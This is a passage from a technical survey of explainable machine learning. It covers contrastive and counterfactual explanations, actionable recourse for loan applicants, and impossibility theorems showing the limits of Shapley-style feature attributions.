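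Watson anticipates the charge of confirmation bias. He replies that sometimes no case will fit the user's description, that small reference groups give unstable scores, which a statistical test should catch, and that users must state their choices openly. In the COMPAS example, 356 people fit the description, so only the last reply helps. That reply is good if someone also publishes the scores for the references the user rejected.

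Tailoring an explanation isn't wrong in itself. In another of Watson's examples, two diabetes patients, Bert and Ernie, have identical data but different tastes in food. Bert won't give up bread, and with references chosen to suit him, body mass index scores 95 and blood pressure 29. Ernie won't give up meat, and with references chosen to suit him, the scores are 43 and 67. Both sets of scores are valid answers. A doctor could also show each man both sets and let him decide what to eat.

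### Another output as the foil

These methods compare one person with others, but we can also ask why a model labelled a picture "cat" rather than "dog". The foil is then another output for the same input. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) studies this kind of question for networks of arguments that support or attack each other, and one of its methods uses Shapley values. The explanation is the difference between a feature's scores for the two outputs. If fur scores 0.2 for both "cat" and "dog", it scores 0 in the contrast because it supports both labels equally.

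The paper proves that subtraction is the only option under a few conditions, one of which is that swapping fact and foil should only reverse the signs. Subtraction also applies to classifiers, but the explanation is still relative to an average. Because of additivity, the differences between the Shapley scores for "cat" and "dog" are the Shapley scores of a model that outputs the "cat" score minus the "dog" score. They explain why "cat" leads "dog" by more than it does on average. To explain why it leads at all, we would still have to choose a reference input for which the two scores are equal.

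*Why this and not that?* (2025) uses logic rather than averages to separate what two cases have in common from what distinguishes them. In one version of the problem, the answer is a CXp with as few features as possible.

### Recent work on reference choice

Researchers have lately treated the references as something to choose and report, though they differ on how much the choice matters. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tables of data rarely have a neutral reference, and that using zeros, means or medians can fundamentally change what the scores describe. *RelShap* (2026) says that choosing between the training data and the full data set has a negligible effect. These claims are compatible because switching between samples from the same population does not change the question being asked, the way switching from all applicants to accepted applicants does. *RelShap* makes an exception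 for references whose distribution differs greatly from that of the training data.

Small samples can give different answers even when they come from the same population. With 100 references, Merrick and Taly's estimate of the attribution to the hour of the day was −10, with a confidence interval from −36 to 15. With all their test data, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* adds that some users replace the data with a few cluster centres to save time, which changes the quantity they are estimating as well as the precision.

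*OperatorSHAP* (2026) compared two baselines for neural networks that simulate physical processes such as flow through porous rock. One set missing values to zero and the other set them to the sample's mean. The explanations scored about equally well on faithfulness with either baseline. But each baseline had its own explainer and its own standard of comparison, so similar scores don't show that the explanations agreed. The paper notes that maps made with different baselines need not be correlated. It recommends the mean for quantities such as density, where zero is not a physically valid value. This kind of faithfulness test can measure how well an explanation works for a given baseline, but not whether that baseline fits the question an engineer wants to ask.

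Another possible criterion is similarity to the case being explained. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) explains unusual energy readings by comparing them with the most similar background cases. This partly fits Lipton's view, as Miller reports it, that a sensible contrast needs a fact and a foil with largely similar histories. But if the similar cases include other anomalies, they may share the feature that made the reading unusual, and that feature would then score close to zero.

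### The contrasts nobody asked about

A well-chosen reference gives the right total, but the formula still divides that total among the features by averaging. Suppose Ruth differs from one successful applicant in ten features. Each feature's score is a weighted average of 512 contrasts between inputs that mix the two applicants' values. One contrast includes Ruth's actual values and another includes the successful applicant's, each with a tenth of the weight. The other 510, with four fifths of the weight, compare one mixture with another. With 100 successful applicants, there are 51,200 contrasts for each feature.

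Averaging the contrasts is harmless in an additive model, because all the contrasts for a given feature and reference are equal. When features interact, it can give a misleading answer to a reasonable question. In the critics' model that outputs 1 if $x_1 = 1$ and $2x_2$ otherwise, the decisive $x_1$ scored 0 when (1, 1) was compared with (0, 0). This happened because the average included the mixture (0, 1), which has an output of 2, though nobody asking about those two inputs would mention it.

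Lipton's account doesn't offer a better division. He acknowledges that real cases seldom differ in only one cause, and he leaves open what an explanation requires when several differences work together or against each other. The Shapley formula at least gives a definite answer, in shares that add up to the gap the person asked about. But when two features interact, the person may well want to hear that both were needed, or that either would have been enough, instead of each feature's share.

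## What would have to change: counterfactual explanations and recourse

An applicant refused a loan may care more about what would get her approved than about how much each feature contributed to the refusal. A counterfactual explanation gives an input close to hers that the model would approve. For example, the bank could tell her that she would have got the loan with an income of $50,000 instead of $40,000. Unlike a contrastive explanation (CXp), a counterfactual explanation gives the new values and is meant to keep the change small.

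### The closest approved input

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define the search as an optimisation problem. Let $x$ be the applicant's input, $y'$ the output she wants, and $d(x,x')$ the distance between her input and a changed one:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x')$$

The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and the second penalizes moving far from the original input. In practice the program finds the best $x'$ for one value of $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and searches again until the output is close enough to $y'$.

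The distance has to put dollars and years on one scale. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how far people's values typically lie from the median:

$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

Suppose a model adds one point for each $1,000 of income, subtracts two for each $1,000 of debt, and approves anyone with at least 30 points. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and debts of $10,000 has 20 points. She could gain the other 10 by earning $10,000 more or by paying off $5,000 of debt. If the MADs are $20,000 for income and $4,000 for debt, dividing each change by its feature's MAD gives distances of 0.5 and 1.25, so the closest approved input is the one with the higher income.

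If we squared the changes before adding them, the closest approved input would have about $8,600 more income and $700 less debt. Wachter and colleagues prefer the plain sum because the closest approved input then tends to differ in only a few features, which makes the explanation easier to follow.

The applicant can use this answer without knowing how the model works. However, the closest input may not be the most useful one, because she might be able to pay off $5,000 but not earn $10,000 more. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a single counterfactual may depend on something the person can't change, and recommend giving her several different ones.

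### Changes a person can make

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, put the limits on what she can do into the problem itself. They define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features she can act on. If $a$ is a list of changes, $A(x)$ is the set of changes open to her and +1 stands for approval, the problem is

$$\min_{a\in A(x)} \mathrm{cost}(a;x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+a)=+1$$

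An applicant cannot change her age, and she can gain a doctorate but not lose one, so recourse must be limited to actions she can take. Ustun and colleagues consider only linear classifiers and use a solver that either finds the easiest such action that would change the decision or proves that none exists. Other methods can fail to find a counterfactual when one exists, so their failures don't prove that an applicant has no recourse.

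Ustun and colleagues use percentiles to measure the difficulty of an action, which they call its cost. To check a whole model, they use the largest percentile shift the action requires in any feature. A minimum cost of 0.25 means that every route to approval moves some feature by at least 25 percentiles. To advise one person, they use a cost based on the logarithm of the share of people who remain above her, which rises steeply near the top of the scale. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile halves that share and has a cost of 0.69, while moving from the 50th to the 55th has a cost of only 0.11.

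In one experiment, researchers trained credit models on data about 30,000 people, raising a penalty that sets more weights to zero as it grows. Raising the penalty hardly affected the test error, but the median cost of recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39, and some people lost recourse altogether. The cause was a feature that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted. A developer could restore recourse by recording only recent defaults.

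Another experiment left everyone under 35 out of the training data. The median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.66 under the resulting model, compared with 0.14 under a model trained on all ages.

### Why a score does not give a change

A Shapley score doesn't show how far to change a feature, or even in which direction. Kumar and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that has only one feature:

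$$f(x) = 2-(x-1)^2, \qquad X\sim N(0,1)$$

The average of $(X-1)^2$ is 2, so the average output is 0. A person at $x=1$ gets an output of 2, and because the model has only one feature, that feature scores +2. This output is the maximum, so changing her value in either direction would lower it, even though her above-average value and positive score might lead her to expect that a higher value would raise it.

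A person also can't tell from a negative score whether to raise or lower $x$. People at $x=-1$ and $x=3$ both get an output of −2 and a score of −2, but to improve the output, the first would have to raise $x$ and the second would have to lower it.

Kumar and colleagues add that choosing a desirable reference input doesn't solve the problem, because each score would still average over mixtures of the two inputs. (Impossibility theorems extend the difficulty well beyond toy examples.)

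Scores are more informative for a linear model, but still incomplete. In the points example, suppose the average applicant has an income of $50,000 and debts of $8,000. The refused applicant's income then scores −10 and her debt −4. Raising her income to the average would add 10 points, just enough for approval. Reducing her debt to the average would add only 4, but she could still get the loan by paying off $5,000, which would take her debt below the average. To work this out, she would need the weight on debt and the approval threshold as well as the scores.

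### Decisions that do not follow the scores

Lenders usually turn a model's output into a decision by applying a threshold, and a feature can move the output a long way without affecting the decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, show this with three features that all equal 1 and a reference input of zeros. The decision is positive if the output is at least 1, and the output is

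$$A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$$

The output is 22, and the Shapley scores are 6, 6 and 10. The third feature has the highest score but can't affect the decision. It adds to the output only when the first or second feature is present, and either of those is already enough for a positive decision.

The obvious remedy is to explain the decision, coded as 1 or 0, instead of the output. The scores become 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which is an improvement. But two quite different rules produce the same scores:

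| Output behind the decision | Scores for the decision | Smallest changes that reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$ | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | Features 1 and 2 together |
| $A_1A_2$ | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | Feature 1 or feature 2 |
| $(A_1 + A_2)(1 - A_3) + A_1A_2(3A_3 - 2)$ | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | Any one of the three |

In the last row the third feature scores 0, yet changing it alone reverses the decision. It adds 1 in the two orders where it comes last and subtracts 1 in the two where it comes second. These contributions cancel out in the average, but only the contribution it makes when it comes last matters to someone thinking of changing it. Fernández-Loría and colleagues don't count this as an error in SHAP, because SHAP was not designed to explain decisions.

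Their first case study uses 71,938 LendingClub loans and a simulated lender that refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 23%. SHAP ranked the same features as most important for two of the refused borrowers, but one borrower had six counterfactual explanations and the other had 15. The only explanation they shared was that the loan was too large.

For the second borrower, Fernández-Loría and colleagues also considered changing only the loan amount and income. Each feature scored 1/2, and changing either to its average would have been enough to change the decision. With a threshold 2.5 percentage points stricter, the borrower would have had to change both, but each feature still scored 1/2. So the ambiguity in the table also occurs with a trained model and real loans.

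The second study uses likes on 10,822 Facebook pages to predict which of 587,745 users are over 50. An imaginary advertiser targets the top 1%, those with a predicted probability above 41.1%. One 34-year-old who had liked 64 pages had a predicted probability of 42%. Removing any one of five likes, including those for Paul McCartney, Elvis Presley and Neil Young, would have taken him out of the targeted group. Finding these explanations took a tenth of a second.

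Five runs of SHAP on the same decision gave different sets of top three pages, and only McCartney appeared in all five. Using eight times as many samples made the top three consistent, but each run took 21 seconds instead of 3. This inconsistency is a problem with estimating the scores rather than with what they mean. The counterfactual explanations were short partly because this user was barely over the threshold.

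In the third study, a charity multiplies the outputs of two models, one for the chance that a household donates and one for the amount, and writes to the households in the top 5%. For one household, its average past gift has a negative score in the model of the amount, but it appears in all six counterfactual explanations of the decision to write. Scores for one of the two models are a poor guide to a decision that depends on both. These cases are illustrations, so they don't show how often a feature's score fails to reflect its role in a decision.

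### Testing the top features

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, come closer to measuring this. They took 200 predictions from each of three data sets and ranked the features with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input. They then searched for counterfactuals with the method of Wachter and colleagues and with DiCE, a program that looks for several diverse ones.

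To measure how necessary a feature's value was, they let the search change only that feature and counted how often it succeeded. To measure how sufficient it was, they held the feature fixed, let the search change everything else, and checked how much less often it succeeded.

On German credit data with 20 features, changing only one of the three highest-ranked features reversed the prediction less than half the time, and often less than 30% of the time. Changing the other features while holding a top feature fixed almost always reversed it, and fixing that feature made almost no difference to the search for such changes. Mothilal and colleagues conclude that highly ranked features are often neither necessary nor sufficient for a prediction.

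The comparison is lopsided because it sets one feature against the 17 outside the top three. A single feature out of 20 will rarely guarantee a prediction, whatever method ranked it first. Among the top three, features with higher scores were generally more necessary, with one exception in LIME's rankings. Starting with the top feature would therefore have given an applicant a better chance of success than starting with the third, but would not have guaranteed it.

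Mothilal and colleagues also turned counterfactuals into importance scores by counting how often each feature changed. On the German data, the correlation between DiCE's counts and the scores from SHAP or LIME was below 0.25, and sometimes negative. The two features DiCE changed most often were the number of existing loans and the number of people the applicant had to support, which LIME ranked 13th and 18th.

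Part of this disagreement comes from DiCE, which has to vary more features because it looks for diverse answers. Counts based on the method of Wachter and colleagues agreed better with SHAP and LIME than with DiCE's counts. All the methods agreed well on the LendingClub data, where the company's grade for each loan dominates the prediction.

The choice of method had more serious consequences for a model that predicts hospital admissions from 222 features. An auditor using only LIME would have concluded that demographic features mattered little, whereas SHAP and DiCE both gave them more weight. SHAP's and LIME's scores were almost uncorrelated, so the disagreement is not simply between attributions and counterfactuals.

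### Counterfactuals as reference inputs

If counterfactuals show what to change and scores are easy to read, it makes sense to combine them. Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, use a person's counterfactuals as the reference inputs for her Shapley scores. The scores then compare a refused applicant with similar people whom the model approved, instead of with everybody. Albini and colleagues call the method Counterfactual SHAP, and they add an arrow for each feature to show the direction of change:

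$$\tau_i = \mathrm{sign}\left(E[x'_i]-x_i\right)$$

Here $E[x'_i]$ is the feature's average among the counterfactuals. The arrows solve the problem of direction in the quadratic example. If the model approves outputs of at least 1, the closest approved inputs to −1 and 3 are 0 and 2, respectively. Both people now score −3, but the person at −1 gets an upward arrow and the person at 3 gets a downward one.

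Albini and colleagues compared attribution methods on three public data sets by "counterfactual-ability", their own measure of how well scores suggest changes that would reverse an adverse prediction. They report that their method, using each person's 100 nearest neighbours on the other side of the decision as references, scored highest. The measure is reasonable, but it doesn't test whether applicants make better choices when they see the scores.

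Counterfactual SHAP still doesn't distinguish needing one change from needing two. For example, two banks might refuse an applicant who has neither a high income nor a guarantor. The first bank would approve her if she had either, while the second requires both.

| Bank | Closest approved inputs | Scores of income and guarantor | Arrows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requires either | High income only; guarantor only | −1/2, −1/2 | Up, up |
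| Requires both | High income and guarantor | −1/2, −1/2 | Up, up |

At the first bank, income and the guarantor each score −1 against one reference and 0 against the other, so each averages −1/2. At the second bank, the Shapley formula splits the attribution equally between the two features. The applicant would therefore see identical explanations from both banks, although the counterfactuals in the second column contain the information she needs.

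The arrows can also fail because they depend on an average. If half the approved neighbours have longer loans than hers and half have shorter ones, their average loan length may equal the length of hers, and she gets no arrow.

*On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions on the counterfactuals, Shapley scores are equivalent to importance scores based on how often each feature changes. The first bank is a simple example, because each feature changes in one of the two counterfactuals and has a Shapley score of size 1/2. At the second bank, each feature changes in the only counterfactual, so the two measures agree only if the features share the credit for that counterfactual. Like the Shapley average, a count of changes doesn't show which features have to change together.

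### Objections to counterfactuals

A list of counterfactuals keeps that information, but it can be long, and someone has to decide which ones to show. Fernández-Loría and colleagues reply that a lender can rank them by how useful the reader would find them. They did something similar for the Facebook users by favouring well-known pages. Ranking keeps the list short, but it also lets a lender put its preferred explanation first.

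Counterfactual explanations also depend on the replacement values, much as Shapley scores depend on the baseline. Fernández-Loría and colleagues first explained the LendingClub refusals by comparing borrowers with the average. The first borrower's loan was $16,122 larger than average, and reducing it would have been enough for approval. They then explained the same decisions by the same model using the values expected of an approved applicant with similar characteristics. The loan was now only $123 larger than expected, but the borrower's income was $32,568 lower than expected, and low income became the only explanation.

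A change in a feature may also not correspond to anything a person can or should do. In 2020, Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan examined the hidden assumptions behind counterfactual explanations. Ustun and colleagues unintentionally provide an example in their recourse calculations, which treat every feature except age and number of dependents as changeable. The resulting advice for a 28-year-old includes having one more payment that was 60 to 89 days late. It also includes having one fewer that was 30 to 59 days late, which she can't arrange now. A solver can't exclude such changes unless somebody rules them out in advance.

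Measuring how difficult a change is also requires assumptions. By default, Ustun and colleagues treat a one-percentile change as equally difficult for every feature, although an expert can adjust this.

Features also depend on one another. The LendingClub loans in the case study all had the same interest rate and term, so the amount of a loan determines its monthly instalment. Yet the first borrower's simplest explanation reduces the amount by $16,122 and leaves the instalment $540 above average, a combination that no loan in the study could have. The advice to borrow less still works, because a smaller instalment also lowers the predicted risk.

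Advice to change one feature can fail if the change also affects another feature in a way that lowers the score. Suppose a lender awards one point for each $1,000 of income and two points for each year in the current job. An applicant who leaves a job after five years to earn $10,000 more gains 10 points for income and loses 10 for time in the job. Wachter and colleagues don't require a causal model, though they suggest calculating some changes together, such as income and career. Mothilal and colleagues assume that each feature can change independently and leave causal links to future work. To account for these links, a lender has to know how the applicant's circumstances affect each other as well as how its own model works.

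Finally, the advice may be out of date by the time the applicant has followed it, because the closest approved input is right at the edge of approval. If she raises her income to $50,000, she has exactly the 30 points she needs, and if the bank has retrained its model in the meantime, a slightly lower weight on income is enough for another refusal. The LendingClub borrower who needed one change under the original threshold and two under the stricter one would also have been refused after making the one change if the stricter threshold had been adopted in the meantime.

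Ustun and colleagues define recourse for a fixed model, so their guarantee ends when the bank replaces that model. They suggest actions with a margin of safety to protect people who unknowingly change a feature the advice didn't mention. Such a margin would also help against small changes in the model, but the applicant would have to do more than the current model requires. A bank could instead promise to honour its advice for a year.

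### Reasons and routes

US law requires a lender to send a refused applicant a notice that gives the principal reason. Ustun and colleagues propose adding a list of actions that would lead to approval, because the reason may not help her get credit in future. They say that these actions are not the principal reasons for the decision.

The explanation for a decision can be completely different from advice on what to do about it. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a system that warns a man about his risk of a heart attack but would not have warned him if he were a woman. His sex explains the warning, but he can't act on that. Changing several daily habits might be good advice even if none of them was the main reason for the warning.

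An applicant who wants to dispute the decision needs reasons for it. The bank's file may contain a debt she has already paid, or the model may use her race. Advice restricted to things she can change will leave out her race, so counterfactuals that change features she can't alter are valuable for this purpose. When Wachter and colleagues explained a model of law students' grades, some counterfactuals changed the race of black students, which was evidence that the predictions depended on race. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

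A rejected loan applicant who accepts the decision but wants approval next time needs to know what to change. She also needs to know how large the change is, how much money or effort it would take, and how likely the bank is to still approve her once she has made it. Shapley values don't help much with this, because they divide among her features the gap between her score and the average. If no change she can make would lead to approval, she is better off knowing that than working through a list of suggestions, and a regulator may want to know how many other applicants are in the same position.

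Shapley scores can contribute to the reasons given for a refusal if they explain the decision rather than the estimated risk and use approved applicants as the reference inputs. In the points example, the refused applicant scores 14 points less than an approved applicant who earns $50,000 and owes $8,000. Her lower income accounts for 10 of those points and her debt for 4. Her notice could give those figures to describe how she differs from that applicant, then tell her that $10,000 more income or $5,000 less debt would be enough for approval.

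## What an attribution can reveal about a model's local behaviour

The bank knows its own points formula, so it could tell its refused applicant that $10,000 more income would be enough. Someone who has only the attribution scores must infer what the model would do if her income changed a little. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that for many kinds of model this inference can be no more reliable than a guess.

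Inferring a model's local behaviour from an attribution can be treated as a hypothesis test. The hypothesis concerns one feature of a given input and a small range around that feature's value. An applicant might ask whether raising the feature within that range raises the output. A developer who suspects that the model relies on a coincidence in the training data might ask whether the output depends on the feature at all within that range. A test maps the attribution scores to a yes or no, possibly with some randomness.

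Let $h(\phi)$ be the probability that the test answers yes when it sees the scores $\phi$. Let $F_1$ be the models for which yes is correct and $F_0$ those for which no is correct. The test's sensitivity and specificity are its worst chances of being right about each group:

$$\text{Sens} = \inf_{f\in F_1} h(\phi(f,x)) \qquad \text{Spec} = \inf_{f\in F_0}\left[1-h(\phi(f,x))\right]$$

Someone who ignores the scores and says yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Every such guesser's two numbers add up to 1. The theorem says that if the attribution method is complete and linear, and the class of possible models is rich enough, then for every test

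$$\text{Sens} + \text{Spec} \le 1$$

Completeness, also called efficiency, requires the scores to add up to the prediction minus the baseline. Linearity requires that when a model is a sum of one curve per feature, each feature gets the score the method would give to its curve alone. Shapley scores under marginal removal satisfy both conditions. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one. Bilodeau and colleagues leave conditional removal to future work, but it gives the same scores as marginal removal when the features are independent.

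### Three models with the same score

The proof needs only two models with the same attribution scores and opposite behaviour near the input. Each of the three models below calculates a lender's approval score from income alone. The five incomes are equally common, and each model's output changes linearly between them.

| Income | $20,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
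| Model A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Model C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

An applicant who earns $40,000 gets an output of 0.6 from all three models, which is 0.1 above the average. Income is the only feature, so its score must be 0.1 in each model by completeness. A small raise would help her under model A, hurt her under model B and make no difference under model C.

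Suppose a test returns yes to "would a raise help?" with probability $h$ when the score is 0.1. Its sensitivity can't exceed $h$, because yes is correct for model A, and its specificity can't exceed $1-h$, because no is correct for model B. Their sum is therefore at most 1. Comparing A with C gives the same bound for whether the output depends on income near $40,000.

Adding features doesn't solve the problem. If we add the same curves for debt and age to all three models, linearity keeps each feature's score the same across the three. In general, a complete and linear method must score each feature of a GAM by how far its curve at the applicant's value lies above or below the curve's average, regardless of its slope there. We can therefore bend the curve near her value however we like and keep the score the same by adjusting the curve elsewhere. A model class is rich enough if it allows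 this kind of bending, and Bilodeau and colleagues say that neural networks easily qualify.

Shapley scores are easiest to defend for GAMs, so the difficulty here doesn't come from having to divide interactions among the features' scores. Replacing SHAP with another complete and linear method wouldn't help, because any such method with the same baseline must give these models the same scores. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) reports more broadly that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

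### Asking the model directly

Evaluating each model once at $50,000 gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6, which distinguishes all three. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach in general. They show that once the question is defined, evaluating the model repeatedly can outperform many of the more complex attribution methods.

The number of evaluations needed depends on how fast the output can change. In all three models, the output changes by at most 0.05 per $1,000 of income. Suppose we want to find, to within 0.01, the best output the applicant could get by earning up to $10,000 more. If we evaluate the model at 25 incomes spaced $400 apart, starting at $40,200, every income in the range is within $200 of one we tried, so its output differs by at most 0.01 from one we computed. For a range of width $\delta$, a maximum rate of change $L$ and an error of $\varepsilon$, this method takes $L\delta/(2\varepsilon)$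 evaluations.

Without a limit on the rate of change, queries could miss a narrow spike between two of the incomes. Random queries would find it only with some probability. If the model approves the applicant on 1% of the range, 300 random queries have about a 95% chance of finding an approval, but if it approves her on only 0.01%, they will probably miss it.

Testing 25 values for each of 20 features, one feature at a time, takes 500 model evaluations, which is less work than most ways of estimating Shapley scores. Testing every pair of features takes 118,750 evaluations, and a grid over just five features has nearly ten million points. Querying the model directly therefore works well for narrow questions but badly for broad ones such as "is there anything I could change?". Direct queries also face the objection to marginal removal, because raising someone's income without changing her tax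 payments may not describe any real person. The question then needs to change, for example by specifying how her taxes would move with her income.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes neural networks that attribute their outputs to groups of features, criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering only negative results "without clear suggestions on where to go". This criticism overlooks the part of their paper about queries.

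### Worst cases and ordinary cases

The theorem is a worst-case result. It implies that a test will fail on some pair of models, not that half of all inferences from SHAP scores are wrong. If nine in ten lenders used model A and the rest used model B, someone who always advised applicants to earn more would be right 90% of the time. But she would be just as accurate without the scores, because the score is 0.1 under both models. Scores improve on this accuracy only if they tend to differ between models that behave differently, which may well be true of the models people train.

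Bilodeau and colleagues also tried such tests on trained models. They present the results as ROC curves, which plot how often a test gives a correct positive result against how often it gives a false one as its threshold changes. Guessing produces a diagonal line, and the curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often close to it. They don't report the areas under the curves, so it is hard to quantify how close.

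Attributions can do better when the test resembles what they measure. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) tested a language model that routes its work among specialised subnetworks. It perturbed 12 positions in the input text in the order given by the attributions, then compared the effect on the predicted next token with that of random orders. The attributions beat the random orders for 91% of the predictions when positions were deleted and for 78% when they were inserted. This result isn't a counterexample to the theorem, because deleting a word is a large change, whereas the theorem concerns small ones, and because the attributions for this model were not complete.

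It is easy to escape the theorem by violating one of its conditions. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which scores the internal parts of a language model, proves that its method is neither complete nor linear. The method only compares scores with each other, so adding 5 to all of them changes nothing, and a part scored by itself always gets zero. This puts the method outside the theorem but doesn't show that its scores predict local behaviour. (A method that gives every feature a score of zero isn't complete either.)

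### How simple a model has to be

With a linear model, the applicant can answer her question from the scores. If she earns $50,000, the average is $40,000 and her income has a score of 0.1, then each extra $1,000 adds 0.01 to the output. The only exception is an applicant whose income is exactly average.

It takes very little to lose this. Suppose the feature has a standard normal distribution, as in the quadratic example of Kumar and colleagues, and compare

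$$f(x) = x \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x) = 1 + x - x^2$$

At $x=1$ both output 1. Both average 0, so the feature scores 1 in both. But $f$ rises at a rate of 1 there and $g$ falls at a rate of 1. *Sum-of-Parts* contrasts its own impossibility result, which concerns very simple functions of correlated features, with the complex piecewise linear functions of Bilodeau and colleagues. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, since one squared term is enough to make the direction of a small change unrecoverable. (Not every result with "impossibility" in its title concerns this problem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, argue that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete.)

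Knowing the direction in advance doesn't solve the problem with the scores either. If the law required a lender's output never to fall as income rises, model B would be illegal, but A and C would still be possible and would still have the same score. The applicant would know from the law, rather than the score, that a raise couldn't hurt her.

The scores are more useful over a wider range of inputs. The score of 0.1 shows that these models use income somewhere, because it would be zero if the output were the same at all incomes. For models with several features, a nonzero score under marginal removal shows that the feature changes the output for some combination of values, though that combination may not be near the applicant's and may never occur.

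### What the scores rule out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask more generally whether an explanation tells us anything about the model beyond its prediction. They call an explanation informative if the set of models that would have produced both the prediction and the explanation is less complex than the set that would have produced the prediction. They measure complexity by how well the functions in a set can fit random labels (the Rademacher complexity), so ruling out a few odd models isn't enough.

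By this definition, marginal SHAP scores are uninformative if all we know is that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth. The scores at an input depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that match it exactly on at least one feature. With continuous features, a random sample of other people will almost never include anyone with exactly the applicant's income or age. A deep enough tree can give the people in the sample any outputs and still use its other leaves to produce the same scores for the applicant. The same is true of GAMs whose curves are deep trees.

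Gradients are no more informative for the class of all differentiable functions. A gradient is accurate for an infinitely small change, but the function may reverse direction immediately afterwards. Günther and colleagues show that gradients become informative if the function's steepness and the rate at which its slope changes are limited. SHAP scores become informative if tree depth is limited and the sample used to measure complexity is large enough.

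They conclude that current explanations of single predictions are "meaningless" unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. This is too strong for anyone who knows roughly how the model was trained, since few lenders use trees of unlimited depth. But even an informative explanation may not answer the applicant's question. Suppose a fifth of applicants fall into each of five income bands, centred on the incomes in the table. Two trees of depth 3 can then reproduce models A and B as step functions. SHAP scores are informative about trees of that depth, but they are the same for these two trees, so the applicant still can't learn from them whether to seek a raise.

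### Scores for many people

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns the scores for one input, but a developer usually has scores for thousands. For a GAM, if we plot everyone's income score against their income, the points trace the whole income curve, and the plots for models A, B and C look very different. SHAP users often draw these dependence plots, which are probably the best practical reply to the theorem.

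But the reply works only if features don't interact strongly. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. Across one patient and his 50 nearest neighbours in the data, the SHAP score for age rises with age. Yet if this patient's age increases while his other features stay fixed, the predicted risk falls.

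A two-feature model shows how this can happen. Let the features be independent with an average of zero, and let

$$f(x) = x_1 - 1.5\,x_1x_2$$

Each feature gets half of the interaction, so the scores are $\phi_1 = x_1 - 0.75\,x_1x_2$ and $\phi_2 = -0.75\,x_1x_2$. Among people with $x_2 = 1$, the first feature's score rises by 0.25 for each unit of $x_1$. The second feature's score falls by 0.75 at the same time, so the output falls by 0.5, which the plot for $x_1$ alone does not show.

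The 2026 paper proposes that whoever supplies the scores should also supply an "explanation card" listing which readings are valid. For SHAP, the card shows the dependence plot for a region of similar patients. The supplier also varies the age of each patient in the region and draws the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction as an envelope. The doctor can read the plot as showing roughly how a different age would change the prediction only if the envelope is narrow.

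The card would prevent the mistake, but the envelope is computed by querying the model directly. A doctor who wants to know how a patient's predicted risk changes with age could look at that patient's curve without using the scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes such failures as asking a method a question "it was not designed to answer". This is a fair defence of the formula, but it means SHAP adds little when someone asks about a particular small change and can run the model.

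Many people can't run the model. A refused applicant has one decision and whatever explanation the bank chooses to send. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider whether users or an outside auditor could pool the decisions and explanations they receive and check them for consistency, and derive bounds on how many queries this would take. With explanation cards, the bank does the work instead, since it can query its own model as often as it likes. Applicants would still need a reason to believe the bank had reported the results honestly.

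## Which features to keep when building a model

The developer of the bank's model, unlike an applicant, can choose which features it uses. Collecting each feature takes money or time, and a hospital, for example, may be able to afford only a few diagnostic tests per patient. The developer therefore wants a small set of features that predicts the outcome nearly as well as the full set. Finding such a set is called feature selection.

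In theory there is an ideal set. A Markov blanket of an outcome $Y$ is a set of features $M$ that makes all the other features uninformative about $Y$:

$$P(Y\mid X_M, X_{N\setminus M}) = P(Y\mid X_M)$$

A set of features $M$ is a Markov boundary if, given $M$, the target is independent of all the other features, and we can't remove anything from $M$ without losing this property. A learner that can fit any pattern needs every feature in the boundary and no others.

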